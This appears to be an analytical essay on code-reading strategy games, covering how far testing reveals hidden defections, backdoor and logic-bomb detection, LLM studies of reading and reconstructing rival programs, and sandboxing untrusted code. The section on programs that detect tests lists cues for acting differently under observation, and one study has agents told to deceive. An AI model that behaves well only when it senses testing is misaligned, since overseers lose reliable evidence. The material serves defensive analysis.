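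The test questions should resemble those a player has to answer. The model would predict the next move after a given history, predict the move against a given source text, say whether the program ever defects first, and choose the better of two replies. Scoring the last question in points would show whether the extra correct predictions matter. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% with a separate set of questions for each condition would take about 430 questions per condition, more than SPARC's 239 strategies. Asking the same questions in every condition would reduce that number.

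The newest models in the studies above date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. If a current model's accuracy at choosing the better reply were within a point or two whether it only read the rival program or could also run it, including on long histories and other authors' code, running would add little. A gap like the nine points that o4-mini lost on edge cases would be a clear reason to run every rival. If the gap appeared only on programs that count, index text or compute hashes, a player could tell from the source which rivals to run.

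## What tests miss: rare inputs and programs that recognise a test

A run shows what a rival does on one input, but players want to draw wider conclusions from a set of runs, such as "this program cooperates". A second dispute is how far a clean test record supports such conclusions. Sceptics can quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1972 that testing shows the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Böhme (2026) starts from that remark in *On Estimating Incorrectness in the Absence of Evidence*. A month of testing without finding a bug should inspire more confidence than a minute, and he asks how to quantify the difference.

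### Counting clean tests

The hash program from the first section defects against about 1 source text in 256. If a player runs it on 20 stand-in opponents, meaning programs written or borrowed to test a rival, it returns C every time with probability (255/256)²⁰, or about 92%. The player would need 766 stand-ins for a 95% chance of seeing at least one defection, since that is the smallest n for which (255/256)ⁿ is below 0.05.

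A player who doesn't know a rival's defection rate can calculate an upper bound on it when the rival passes every test. If the rival defects with probability *p* on each test, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05, because a rival with a higher rate would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

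| Clean tests | Chance that the hash program passes them all | 95% upper bound on the defection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 68% | 3.0% |
| 256 | 37% | 1.2% |
| 766 | 5% | 0.39% |
| 3,000 | 0.0008% | 0.10% |

The bound doesn't give the probability that a particular rival is dangerous, because that also depends on how common dangerous programs are among the entrants. If half the entrants always cooperate and the other half submit the hash program, 20 clean tests lower the chance that a rival is a hash program only from 50% to 48%. It takes 753 clean tests to bring that chance below 5%.

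### Triggers that the rival's author chose

The rule of three assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the same population as the inputs the rival will receive in play. For the hash program, almost any set of different texts works because SHA-256 spreads their hashes evenly, but the rule fails if the author picked the trigger.

Suppose a strategy defects in round 50 against a player who has never defected. If a player tests it on a million random 49-move histories and sees no unprovoked defection, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million. That bound is correct for random histories, where the real rate is about 1 in 5.6 × 10¹⁴. But a player who always cooperates produces the history that triggers the defection, so the rate for that player is 100%.

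Testing a rival against stand-in opponents has the same problem in a one-shot game. Twenty variations on tit-for-tat are hardly better than one if the rival's move depends on something they all share. The rival's author can also make its move depend on a feature that serious entries usually have and quick test programs lack, such as code for parsing the opponent's source.

If the rival is deterministic and its code is final, a single run on the player's own source avoids this problem and is more informative than runs on any number of stand-ins. If the player has only the rival's previous version, they can't use that run or the rule of three to predict what the author will change.

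Iterated games make it easier to mistake a narrow test for a broad one. SPARC labels each strategy from a ten-round match against a constant cooperator, and that match covers only ten of the 1,023 histories possible in ten rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner chose ten rounds to catch defections that follow some initial cooperation, but the label would mislead a player in a longer game. A strategy that defects from round 11 onwards is labelled cooperative, yet a steady cooperator would earn 30 points against it over 200 rounds, compared with 600 against tit-for-tat. For a strategy that defects at random, ten rounds without a defection are consistent with a defection rate of up to 26% per round.

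### Line, branch and path coverage

Testers often report coverage alongside the number of tests. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes they have produced at the program's decisions, counting "true" and "false" separately for each `if`. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program. Each is more demanding than the one before, and all three can reach 100% while a defection stays hidden:

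```python
def late_defector(opp_moves):
    limit = 3
    if len(opp_moves) >= 100:
        limit = 0
    move = "C"
    if opp_moves.count("D") >= limit:
        move = "D"
    return move
```

This strategy looks as if it punishes a player who has defected three times. But after 100 rounds the limit drops to zero, and every history contains at least zero defections, so it defects against everyone from round 101. Here are the results of three tests, with cumulative coverage:

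| Test | Move | Lines | Branches | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 past moves, three of them defections | D | 7 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| No past moves | C | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Three past moves, all defections | D | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

All three moves fit the innocent interpretation. A history of 100 cooperations would expose the strategy, but it follows the same path as the first test, so it doesn't raise any of the three measures. Path coverage treats all histories that follow the same path as equivalent, though here only some of them contain a provocation.

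Full path coverage is also usually impractical. A program with 20 independent `if` statements in a row has 40 branch outcomes, and two well-chosen runs can produce them all. It has 1,048,576 paths, so those two runs would cover about 1 in 500,000. Fuzzers therefore tend to use something close to branch coverage. AFL++, a successor to AFL, counts how often a run makes each transition between blocks of code.

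### Estimating what a fuzzer has left unfound

Fuzzing researchers have tried to estimate the remaining risk from the coverage record. *STADS* (2018) borrows its method from ecology and treats testing as species discovery. Each run is a sample, and the pieces of code it reaches are the species. If runs keep finding new species, there are probably many more to find.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug when no earlier input has. Nobody can measure it directly without already knowing the bugs. It is at most the discovery probability, the chance that the next input reaches any new code element, which is at most the expected number of new elements that input reaches. The usual estimate of this expected number, the Good-Turing estimate, is the number of code elements reached exactly once divided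 by the number of runs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches this method for campaigns that have found no vulnerability.

The Good–Turing estimate can be far too high, because one run can reach many new elements at once. In Lee and Böhme's example, after 99 runs there are four elements that only one run has reached, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program, raising the number of such elements to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one element no other run reached, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. On eight benchmark programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's, and a tester who used it to stop at a set level of risk would have wasted about a seventh as much time.

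Both estimators assume that all inputs come from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it builds new inputs from its most successful old ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the older estimators put the risk substantially too low for such fuzzers, because the chance of finding a given error rises as the campaign goes on. A tester who trusts them may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. According to *STADS*, this bias shrinks as discoveries slow down. When Lee and Böhme tried their estimator on coverage-guided fuzzing, its error was up to ten times smaller than that of the Good–Turing estimate.

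These methods were built for software with thousands of branches and reveal little about a short strategy. If the hash program cooperates in 20 runs, all 20 have reached the same code, so no element has appeared exactly once and both estimators give a risk of zero. The true risk is 1 in 256, and the rule of three, which ignores the code, gives a more sensible bound of 13.9%. The estimators would also give zero for `late_defector` once each branch had appeared in two runs. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, mention a policy of stopping when a campaign finds fewer than, say, ten new branches in 15 minutes. A strategy with a dozen branches would meet that condition almost at once, whether or not it hides a defection.

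### How well tools find deliberately hidden conditions

Security researchers have better evidence on planted triggers. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives access to anyone who knows a secret input, and, like a hidden defection, it usually doesn't crash the program. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) adds backdoor detection to the fuzzer AFL++. For each input the fuzzer generates, the tool finds an earlier input that took a similar route through the code and compares the two runs' requests to the operating system. A wrong password that opens a command shell stands out because other wrong passwords only produce an error message.

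Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven of them authentic and ten planted by a colleague who hadn't worked on the tool. It found every one in at least some of its eight-hour runs. Of 180 runs, 156 succeeded, taking an hour and a half on average. In all 24 failures, the fuzzer never generated an input that triggered the backdoor. For one router's web server, all ten runs failed with standard starting inputs. When they supplied bare requests aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses, seven out of ten succeeded. A player who has read a rival's code can aim the fuzzer in the same way.

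Modern fuzzers can also make progress on a stored password that a program checks all at once, as in the single `if` that compares 20 moves. Guessing an eight-character word at random could take up to 256⁸ attempts. AFL++ can split the comparison into single characters, so that each correct one counts as progress and 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts are enough. A fuzzer for Python strategies would need the same feature.

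Fuzzers still cannot set off cryptographic triggers. Kokkonis and colleagues left out the backdoor in the xz compression software, discovered in 2024, because it responds only to input signed with a private key, and no fuzzer could forge that signature in a reasonable time.

The standard test for symbolic execution is a set of small C programs called logic bombs, each of which hides a target behind one known difficulty. *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) tested three popular tools on 62 of them. None triggered any bomb that depended on a loop, a cryptographic function, parallel threads, the program's process number or the presence of a file. Two recent systems, tested on a later version of the set with 53 programs, use language models to get past such obstacles. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated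 Ghost Code* (2026) has a model write helper code for the parts a solver can't handle, and *Symbolon* (2026) transforms the program before analysing it, for instance by limiting a loop.

| Work | Tool | Bombs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Triton | 3 of 62 |
| Xu and colleagues | KLEE | 9 of 62 |
| Xu and colleagues | Angr | 21 of 62 |
| *Defusing Logic Bombs* | KLEE, with different solvers | 17 to 21 of 53 |
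| *Defusing Logic Bombs* | With model-written helper code | 50 of 53 |
| *Symbolon* | Plain symbolic execution | 12 of 53 |
| *Symbolon* | With transformations, 60 seconds each | 50 of 53 |

The improvement is large, but the bombs are small and public, and may have been in the models' training data. Solving a hash bomb is also weaker evidence than it seems. The example that Xu and colleagues print hashes a value taken from a single character, so trying 256 values would solve it. An author who wants to hide a defection can make the hash depend on a whole source text or history.

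### Programs that behave differently under test

All these figures assume that a program treats a test like a real game. A rival may look for signs of a test, cooperate if it finds them and defect if it doesn't. Its defection rate is then 0 in testing and 1 in play, so even a million clean tests are no evidence that it will cooperate in a real game. Duclaux and colleagues proved that tests can't support cooperation in this case.

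A program can look for several kinds of sign that it is being tested. If it reads its opponent's source, it may find a very simple program, such as the constant cooperator that the sample entry in Mennen's 2013 tournament used as a stand-in. BloodyShrimp's entry in that tournament looked for a change in the length of its opponent's text. The clock may show that the contest hasn't started, or that each run begins a few milliseconds after the last. The files present or the process number may also differ from those in the contest.

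In an iterated game, the history can also reveal a test. If the tester passes a rival's function a made-up record of its own past moves, the function can recompute what it would have played and detect any mismatch.

Nobody appears to have measured how often submitted programs recognise a test. The closest data come from logic bombs that depend on process numbers and files, which none of the three tools tested in 2017 could trigger. A symbolic executor varies only the values its user has declared as unknown, which are usually the program's stated inputs.

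### Defences against test recognition

The simplest defence is to give the program nothing to recognise:

- Test with the real source. The final run should use the exact text that the player will submit, so that the rival can't tell the two apart by their input. In an iterated game, the rival's own function should generate its side of the history.
- Match the real environment. The player should use the referee's version of the language, wrapper code, time limit and way of calling the program, which is possible only if the organisers publish them.
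- Forbid access to anything except the stated inputs. A program without a clock, files, network or system information can respond only to what the rules say it receives.

The third defence works best when the referee enforces the same limits in the game. If only the player's own sandbox blocks the clock, a rival that fails to read the time can tell it is being tested. In that case it is safer to supply a plausible time and log the request. The player can also run the rival several times on the same input, changing only the clock, the process number or the working folder. If a deterministic program's move changes, it depends on something outside its stated inputs. This follows the same logic as ROSA's comparison of similar runs but, like other sampling, it can miss rare triggers. The process-number bomb in Xu and colleagues' paper goes off only at 4096, which a handful of variations would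 almost certainly miss.

Forbidding programs to read the clock also hampers honest ones. Several entrants in 2013 ran their opponents under a timer to protect themselves against programs that stall. An organiser could instead provide a function that runs the opponent for a limited number of steps.

### Reading the code for a suspicious condition

Defenders of reading can answer that none of this is easy to hide from someone who has the source. A program can't read the clock without a line that does so, and a strategy that defects from round 101 has to contain the number 100 or something that produces it. This argument is strong when the code is short and ordinary, and it is why the combined procedure begins with a list of conditions.

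But a reader can see a condition without knowing when it holds. One logic bomb takes a number from the input, repeatedly halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and goes off if it reaches 1 after exactly 25 steps. The rule is easy to read, but hardly anyone could say which inputs satisfy it without calculating. The character 7 sets off the bomb, because the program converts it to 101, which reaches 1 in 25 steps. A reader should run such a condition in an interpreter.

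Readers can also overlook conditions. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025), GPT-4o read C programs and tried to reproduce the files that KLEE would generate. The number of files depends on how many paths a program has, and GPT-4o got it exactly right only 20% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and finding one odd condition is easier than counting every path. But the result suggests that a player should check a model's list of conditions against a coverage report before treating it as complete.

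A program's author may also be working against the reader. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, a model judge flagged programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. Only agents told to deceive wrote such programs with any frequency. The xz backdoor is hard to analyse without running it because it modifies its own code as it runs.

Suspicious-looking conditions are common in harmless programs. Stringer, a 2017 tool, looks for backdoors by examining a program's stored text without running it. Kokkonis and colleagues found that it was about 1,900 times faster than ROSA but detected only 4 of the 17 backdoors. It also left an analyst 308 pieces of text to check on average, compared with 7 inputs for ROSA. Stringer applies a crude rule to compiled programs, so a language model reading short Python source should do much better. The model would still have to decide whether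 a line that reads the clock is there for ordinary timing or to trigger hidden behaviour.

### Evidence that would decide it

In the missing experiment, people and models would write pairs of programs, one honest and one with a hidden trigger for defection. Some of the triggers would depend on signs of a test. The writers should know which methods the analysts will use, as real opponents might. Analysts would work under three conditions: reading only, testing only, and both. Half the testers would have the referee's exact environment and their own final source, and the other half would have stand-ins in an ordinary sandbox. Distinguishing an 80% detection rate from a 95% one would take about 75 hidden triggers per condition.

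The honest programs matter as much as those with hidden triggers, because a method that flags every program would catch every trigger but lose the gains from cooperation. Scoring the matches in points would account for both missed triggers and false alarms, and would show how often a missed trigger goes off in play. If testers that used their real source and a matched environment lost almost nothing to hidden triggers, a clean result from such tests would be enough for one game. Searching for rare inputs would then matter mainly to players who expect to change their own code or face the same rival again.

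## Whether seeing and running rival code improves play

A player who can predict a rival's output perfectly still has to write a program that uses the prediction, so whether better analysis leads to better results is a separate dispute. The argument that it does is that a player who knows the rival's code knows which reply to write. The argument against is that models may be poor at turning that knowledge into a better program, or may learn as much from playing a few rounds. Most of the evidence comes from programming contests in which models write programs that compete for territory, chips or survival.

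### Tournaments in which both sides see the code

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, ran 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each between eight models in six such games. In each round, both models have up to 30 steps to edit their programs, then the programs play each other and each model receives the logs. Only what a model writes into its files carries over between rounds, and normally neither model sees the other's program.

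In one variant, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also received the program that their opponent had used in the previous round. Each pair played ten tournaments:

| Model | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code | Rounds won | Change from playing without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

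GPT-5 inspected its opponents' code least often and gained the most, and Yang and colleagues conclude that frequent inspection doesn't necessarily bring an advantage. But the experiment can't show whether having the code helped. Because all three models received it, and one model loses every round that another wins, their win rates have to average about 50% however useful the code is. To measure its value, an experimenter would have to give it to only one side.

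The changes are also uncertain. Each model played 300 rounds, so if the rounds were independent, the standard error of each change would be about 4 points. GPT-5's gain is roughly twice that. But one model often wins most of a tournament, so the rounds aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

It isn't clear which game the models played, because the main text names Core War and the appendix names Halite, a game about capturing territory. The win rates without the code (66.8%, 55.0% and 28.2%) fit Halite, where GPT-5 had the highest rating of the three. In Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 442 Elo points (Elo is a rating based on wins and losses). A lead that size implies that Claude would win about 93% of tournaments between them.

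Yang and colleagues also looked at how often models ran their own programs before submitting them. They had GPT-5 judge the transcripts of the main tournaments and compared its judgements with those of human annotators on 100 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one round in five. Yet o3 finished third overall, 46 Elo points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 in first and 120 ahead of the next model, so frequent testing was not necessary for a good result.

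Models also misread the evidence they had. Every model except the two Claude Sonnets made changes that nothing in the logs or tests supported in more than 65% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a loss in 17% of rounds overall, and in 46% of rounds of BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid. It won 71% of all rounds, but less than a third of those that came right after a loss. Part of that drop is inevitable because losses are more common against strong opponents, but it doesn't suggest that the model adapts quickly.

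### Recovering a hidden program from its play

Players don't always have the rival's source, so they may have to infer its strategy from its moves. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75 programs of 29 to 443 lines that models had written for CodeClash, 15 from each of five games.

The model being tested never sees the hidden program's code. It works for five rounds of up to 30 steps each. In each round it watches the hidden program play 20 opponents, and it may write up to five opponents of its own to provoke informative behaviour. It then submits a program meant to act like the hidden one.

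Rahmani and colleagues score a submission by comparing its moves with the hidden program's in situations that the hidden program meets in fresh matches. The difference in each situation runs from 0 for identical moves to 1 for completely different ones. In BattleSnake any wrong direction counts as 1, whereas in poker a bet of 90 chips is close to a bet of 100 and far from folding. The average over all situations is the behavioural distance. If a simple starting program has a distance of 0.60 and the model's best version has 0.15, the model has closed 75% of the initial distance.

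The twelve models in the main comparison closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the gap. GPT-5's best programs still chose the wrong direction in about 15% of BattleSnake positions, compared with 35% for the best of five programs picked at random from other entrants. GPT-5.5, working at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, closed 83% of the gap.

These scores use each model's best round. Depending on the model, between 16% and 55% of the reconstructions were worse at the end than in an earlier round, so a player who kept the last version would do worse than these scores suggest. The distance covers only situations that came up in the matches, so a rare hidden branch would barely affect it.

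Spending more didn't reliably produce a better reconstruction. GPT-5.5 cost about $7 to $13 in API charges per run, depending on reasoning effort. GPT-5, which did best with the standard tools, cost $1 to $3, as did GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Gemma 4 (31B) closed 51% for about $0.06.

Rahmani and colleagues then had four models repeat the task without writing their own test opponents. These are the average distances that remained, so lower is better:

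| Model | Watching only | Watching and testing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro gained much, and it improved in all five games. GPT-5 improved in four. The quality of the test opponents the models wrote probably matters. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive longer and so reveal how the hidden program played in more varied positions, while GPT-5.4 mini often submitted an opponent that stood still. Some of the weaker models' test opponents crashed, which used up part of the allowance and revealed nothing.

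The gains are small compared with the noise. Most models attempted each target once. When Gemma 4 repeated the whole benchmark five times, its scores in three of the games varied about as much between repetitions as between targets.

### A tournament with no code, recovered code and true code

In the next experiment, only one side gets the rival's code. A model writes a program to beat a fixed opponent over five rounds of 30 simulated matches each, and sees the results after every round. In one condition it gets only the rules of the game. In the second it also gets a reconstruction of the opponent's program from the first experiment, and in the third it gets the opponent's real source code. Five models played against 20 opponents from four games.

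All five models won least often with no code, more often with the reconstruction and most often with the true code. However, the reconstructions were better than a player could normally expect, because Rahmani and colleagues chose the five opponents in each game that models had reconstructed most accurately.

The weaker models gained most from the true code. For GPT-5, the three conditions gave nearly the same results over the whole match. The true code gave it a large advantage in the first round, but this advantage shrank towards zero as GPT-5 learned from playing without the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast improved little by playing, so the code remained useful to them throughout.

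Rahmani and colleagues also report that, for each model, the gain from the code was larger against opponents that the model rarely beat without it. The correlations range from −0.41 to −0.81 for the true code and from −0.43 to −0.66 for the reconstruction. Part of this is arithmetic, because the gain is the win rate with code minus the win rate without it. Bad luck in the matches without code therefore lowers the baseline and raises the apparent gain. A model that already wins 95% of its matches can also gain at most 5 percentage points. The different patterns over the five rounds are better evidence that weaker models benefit more.

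The number of runs is uncertain. The main text gives 540 and the appendix 720. Both give about 81,000 simulations, which fits 540 runs of 150 (5 × 30) simulations each. But five models, three conditions, 20 opponents and three repetitions would require 900 runs. The most likely explanation is that some models had fewer repetitions than the paper describes.

The first-round result matters most for program games, because a player in a one-shot game has no later rounds to learn from. In that round, even GPT-5 gained a lot from the true code. The experiment may also understate the gain, because the prompt discouraged exploits that depend on details of the opponent's code. A player who knows that the rival's code is final can safely use them.

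The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading the opponent's code from the effect of running it. The models worked in a terminal and could have run the code, but Rahmani and colleagues don't report how often the models did. The code is also more useful against a fixed opponent than against one that rewrites its program every round.

### Writing a reply and improving it by playing

Another line of work has models write replies to a whole set of rival programs. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, start with one program and repeat the following steps 20 times:

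1. Play all the programs written so far against each other and compute an equilibrium mixture, which assigns each program a probability so that no program in the set beats the mixture on average.
2. Give a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the source code of the programs in the mixture or a description of them, and ask for a program that beats it.
3. Play the new program against the mixture. In one version of the method, the model revises a losing program up to ten times.
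4. Add the program to the set.

They tested the results in a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match, against 43 programs from past competitions that the method had not trained against. The table shows the average score against all 43, the loss to the most damaging of them, and the first figure minus the second:

| What the model received | Revisions | Average score | Worst loss | Difference |
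|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the rivals | None | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Descriptions of the rivals | Up to 10 | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| Source code of the rivals | Up to 10 | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |

With the same revision method, the model did much better with source code than with descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions leave out details the model can use. However, the source-code version was given only the five most heavily weighted rivals, so this selection may explain some of the difference.

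Revising programs by playing them halved the worst loss but also lowered the average score. A more intensive evolutionary search lowered both further, to a worst loss of 25.2 and an average score of 50.5. Hennes and colleagues explain that the equilibrium mixture gives weak programs little weight, so the search favours programs that hold up against strong rivals over ones that exploit weak rivals. Revising against a few strong rivals can produce a program that misses easy points, so a player should choose test opponents that match the field it expects.

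*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do when they can play opponents but not read their source code. It uses 12 games from an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that people had entered. An agent can play up to 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and be evaluated against the whole field up to 16 times. It sees detailed replays of the test matches but no opponent's source code, except that of one reference program that ranked 40th.

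Claude Opus 5.5 finished first in six of the 12 games, and no model finished first in the other six. Strong models can therefore write a winning program without seeing the winning entries' code. But they worked on each game over many matches, which a player in a one-shot game can't do.

The agents benefited from seeing how a match went as well as who won. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared the two conditions in three games with one model, GLM-5.3:

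| Game | Elo and rank with replays | Elo and rank with win or loss only |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2,236 (1st) | 1,710 (11th) |
| AntWar | 1,119 (9th) | 881 (22nd) |
| Miracle | 1,528 (15th) | 1,461 (23rd) |

The result is in the same direction in every game, but the gap in Miracle could be due to chance. In the main experiment, GLM-5.3 scored 1,437 in Miracle with replays, less than it scored here without them.

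The agent also did better in all three games when it picked its own opponents than when they were drawn at random or taken only from the top four. Always playing the top four gave the worst results. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated heavy defeats give the agent little it can act on. In two games, a fixed sequence of gradually stronger opponents worked best.

More matches brought limited gains. Tripling the match budget in four games where GLM-5.3 had done badly left its best result unchanged in two, and raised it from 26th to 19th in one and from 9th to 6th in the other. In Miracle, the agent did better by watching other programs play each other than by watching its own matches, finishing 15th instead of 26th. In AntWar, it did worse that way, finishing 19th instead of 5th. A player who is stuck may therefore learn more from matches between its rivals than from more of its own.

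### Winning and cooperating

Almost all of these contests are zero-sum or reward only winning. In such games, better analysis by both sides largely cancels out, and players have good reason to hide their strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma is different, since two players who can read each other's programs may each get 3 points instead of 1. Win rate doesn't measure that gain, because two copies of a program that cooperates only with its own copies draw with each other, just as two programs that always defect do.

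The games also require different skills. To win at poker or BattleSnake, a player looks for a weakness in the rival's program. In a social dilemma, it has to recognise that the rival will cooperate under some condition, meet that condition, and write a program that the rival can recognise in turn. A model that gains nothing from reading code in CodeClash could still gain a lot from it in a social dilemma, or the reverse.

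The most direct evidence on social dilemmas comes from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who had Kimi K2 agents play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. They measured how much each submitted program uses its opponent's source code during play by marking the input that contains the source and tracing where it flows through the program's variables, function calls and conditions. In both games, this use was highest in the first of the ten meta-rounds and then dropped sharply.

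One reason may be that the first program has no other information to go on. From the second meta-round, the model can read the rival's previous program and the record of play before it writes, so it can put its conclusions into the new program. According to a GPT-4o judge, all but 9.9% of the later programs still reacted to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents dropped their code parsers in favour of variants of tit-for-tat, while in the Coin Game they mostly grew more complex.

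This decline suggests that, in a repeated game where simple reciprocity works, checking the rival's code during play adds little once the history is available. Inspection may still have been useful, since a model that has read a rival's program and found tit-for-tat needs no parser to play well against it. A parser or a simulator could matter most in the one-shot game, where there is no history.

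Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also compared agents told only to maximise their payoff, agents told to do so without deception, and agents told to deceive wherever it helped. The deceptive agents didn't score much more than their opponents, and all three kinds generally earned most when paired with the non-deceptive agents. That is encouraging for cooperation between programs that can read each other. But every agent could see its rival's code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation depended on that access, and tit-for-tat sustains cooperation in the iterated game without it. Lin and colleagues' experiments with coordination games have the same limitation.

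### An experiment that would settle the point

The tournament by Rahmani and colleagues is a good template because it gives the rival's code to only one side. The same design would work for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with four conditions: no code, code to read, code to read and run, and the full set of tools, including a fuzzer and a solver. The rivals should include constant programs, programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves, programs that reward cooperation, and programs with hidden triggers. The models should submit a single program, with no practice matches against the real rival. The score should compare the points they earn with the most that any program could earn against that rival.

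In the earlier example, a reader who predicts each move correctly 88% of the time loses about 0.21 points per game through mistakes against an equal mix of the four kinds of rival. If running the code removed that whole loss, an experiment in which each model faces the same rivals under both conditions would need only about 70 rivals to detect the difference reliably. Detecting a gain half that size would take roughly four times as many, if the scores varied as much.

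A second stage would let both sides see and run each other's code, then compare each pair's total points with those of pairs without access. This would show whether analysis creates cooperation or only helps one player exploit the other. In some matches, players should also rewrite their programs between rounds, because analysis from the last round may be useless once the rival's code changes.

If models scored as well by only reading an opponent's code as by also running it, a player could skip the sandbox in ordinary games. If running the code helped only against programs with hidden triggers, its value would depend on how many such programs a player expects to meet. If extra tools made predictions more accurate but didn't raise scores, the problem would be in writing the reply, which better analysis would not fix.

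## How to run untrusted opponent code safely

A rival's program may have been written by someone with a reason to cheat, so running it is risky for the player. The fourth dispute is whether that risk outweighs what the player learns from running it.

The argument against running an opponent's code is that the possible harm exceeds the possible gain. In the earlier example, a player who only reads the code loses about 0.21 points per game to mistakes, so running it can gain at most that much. A program that copied the player's passwords would do far more damage. But a program can only steal what it can reach. In a sandbox that holds only the two source texts and has no outside connections, hostile code can do little except return a move. Whether to run the code therefore depends on whether players can build such a sandbox, and whether they do.

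### What hostile code could do

A hostile program has five main ways to do harm:

- It can use up time or memory, so that the match never ends or the player's machine crashes.
- It can read the evaluator's files, which may include passwords, access keys for paid services or notes on other rivals.
- It can contact the network and send out what it has read. The sandbox always contains the player's own source code, because the rival's program needs it as input. If a player tests a rival before the deadline, the rival's author could receive the player's draft and write a reply to it.
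- It can alter the result by changing the score, the history or the other program's move, if the referee keeps these within its reach.
- It can leave something behind for the next match, such as a file or a process that keeps running. A team of strategies like Slany and Kienreich's could use a leftover file to recognise teammates.

Careless code can cause some of the same trouble. In *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant describes a two-line loop that doubles the length of a list on each pass. By the 34th pass, the list needs about 69 gigabytes for its entries alone.

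### Why restricting Python from the inside fails

The easiest approach is to remove dangerous features, such as the ability to open files, and then run the opponent's function in the player's own Python process. Victor Stinner, a Python developer, worked on such a tool for three years before giving it up. He blames the design itself in *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013).

He released the first version in June 2010, and someone found a way out three months later. He fixed that hole, but people found others. In a 2013 security challenge, participants found two more in less than a day. Each fix also restricted what honest programs could do, until they could not even delete an entry from a dictionary.

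Stinner explains that a sandbox inside the Python interpreter is only as secure as the whole interpreter. Python's core had more than 126,000 lines of C code, and a single mistake anywhere in it could be enough to escape. He also had to drop his sandbox's time limit because it didn't work on long calculations inside C functions. He recommends putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox.

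Later attempts have met the same objection. One proposal was to sandbox code in subinterpreters, which are separate Python runtimes that share one process. A developer answered that each subinterpreter still has the full power of Python and is just as hard to contain. Another stated the general rule as "Run the Python process in a sandbox, don't run a sandbox in Python." Python can also report events such as the opening of a file to a monitoring function, but Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) added a warning that malicious code can easily bypass this monitoring.

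Language-model tools routinely run untrusted code, because they execute code that a model has just written. Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for building agents, includes a restricted Python executor, but Hugging Face's *Python code executors* states that this executor is not a security sandbox. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records an escape from an earlier version, despite its checks before and during the run. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* recommends cloud sandboxes or local containers instead.

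### Layers of isolation

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls files, memory and the network. Programs use these by sending the kernel requests, known as system calls. Most forms of isolation limit which requests get through, or change what answers them. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
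| Check of the code's syntax tree | Obvious forbidden features, before anything runs | Harmful code that looks ordinary | Almost nothing, but it rejects some honest programs |
| Separate process with limits | Endless loops, runaway memory use, floods of output, crashes that spread to the referee | Files and network, which the process can use like any other program | A short start-up, and the referee has to pass all data as text |
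| Container, such as Docker | Access to the host's files, and to the network if the user turns it off | Flaws in the kernel, which the container shares with the host | Usually under a second to start |
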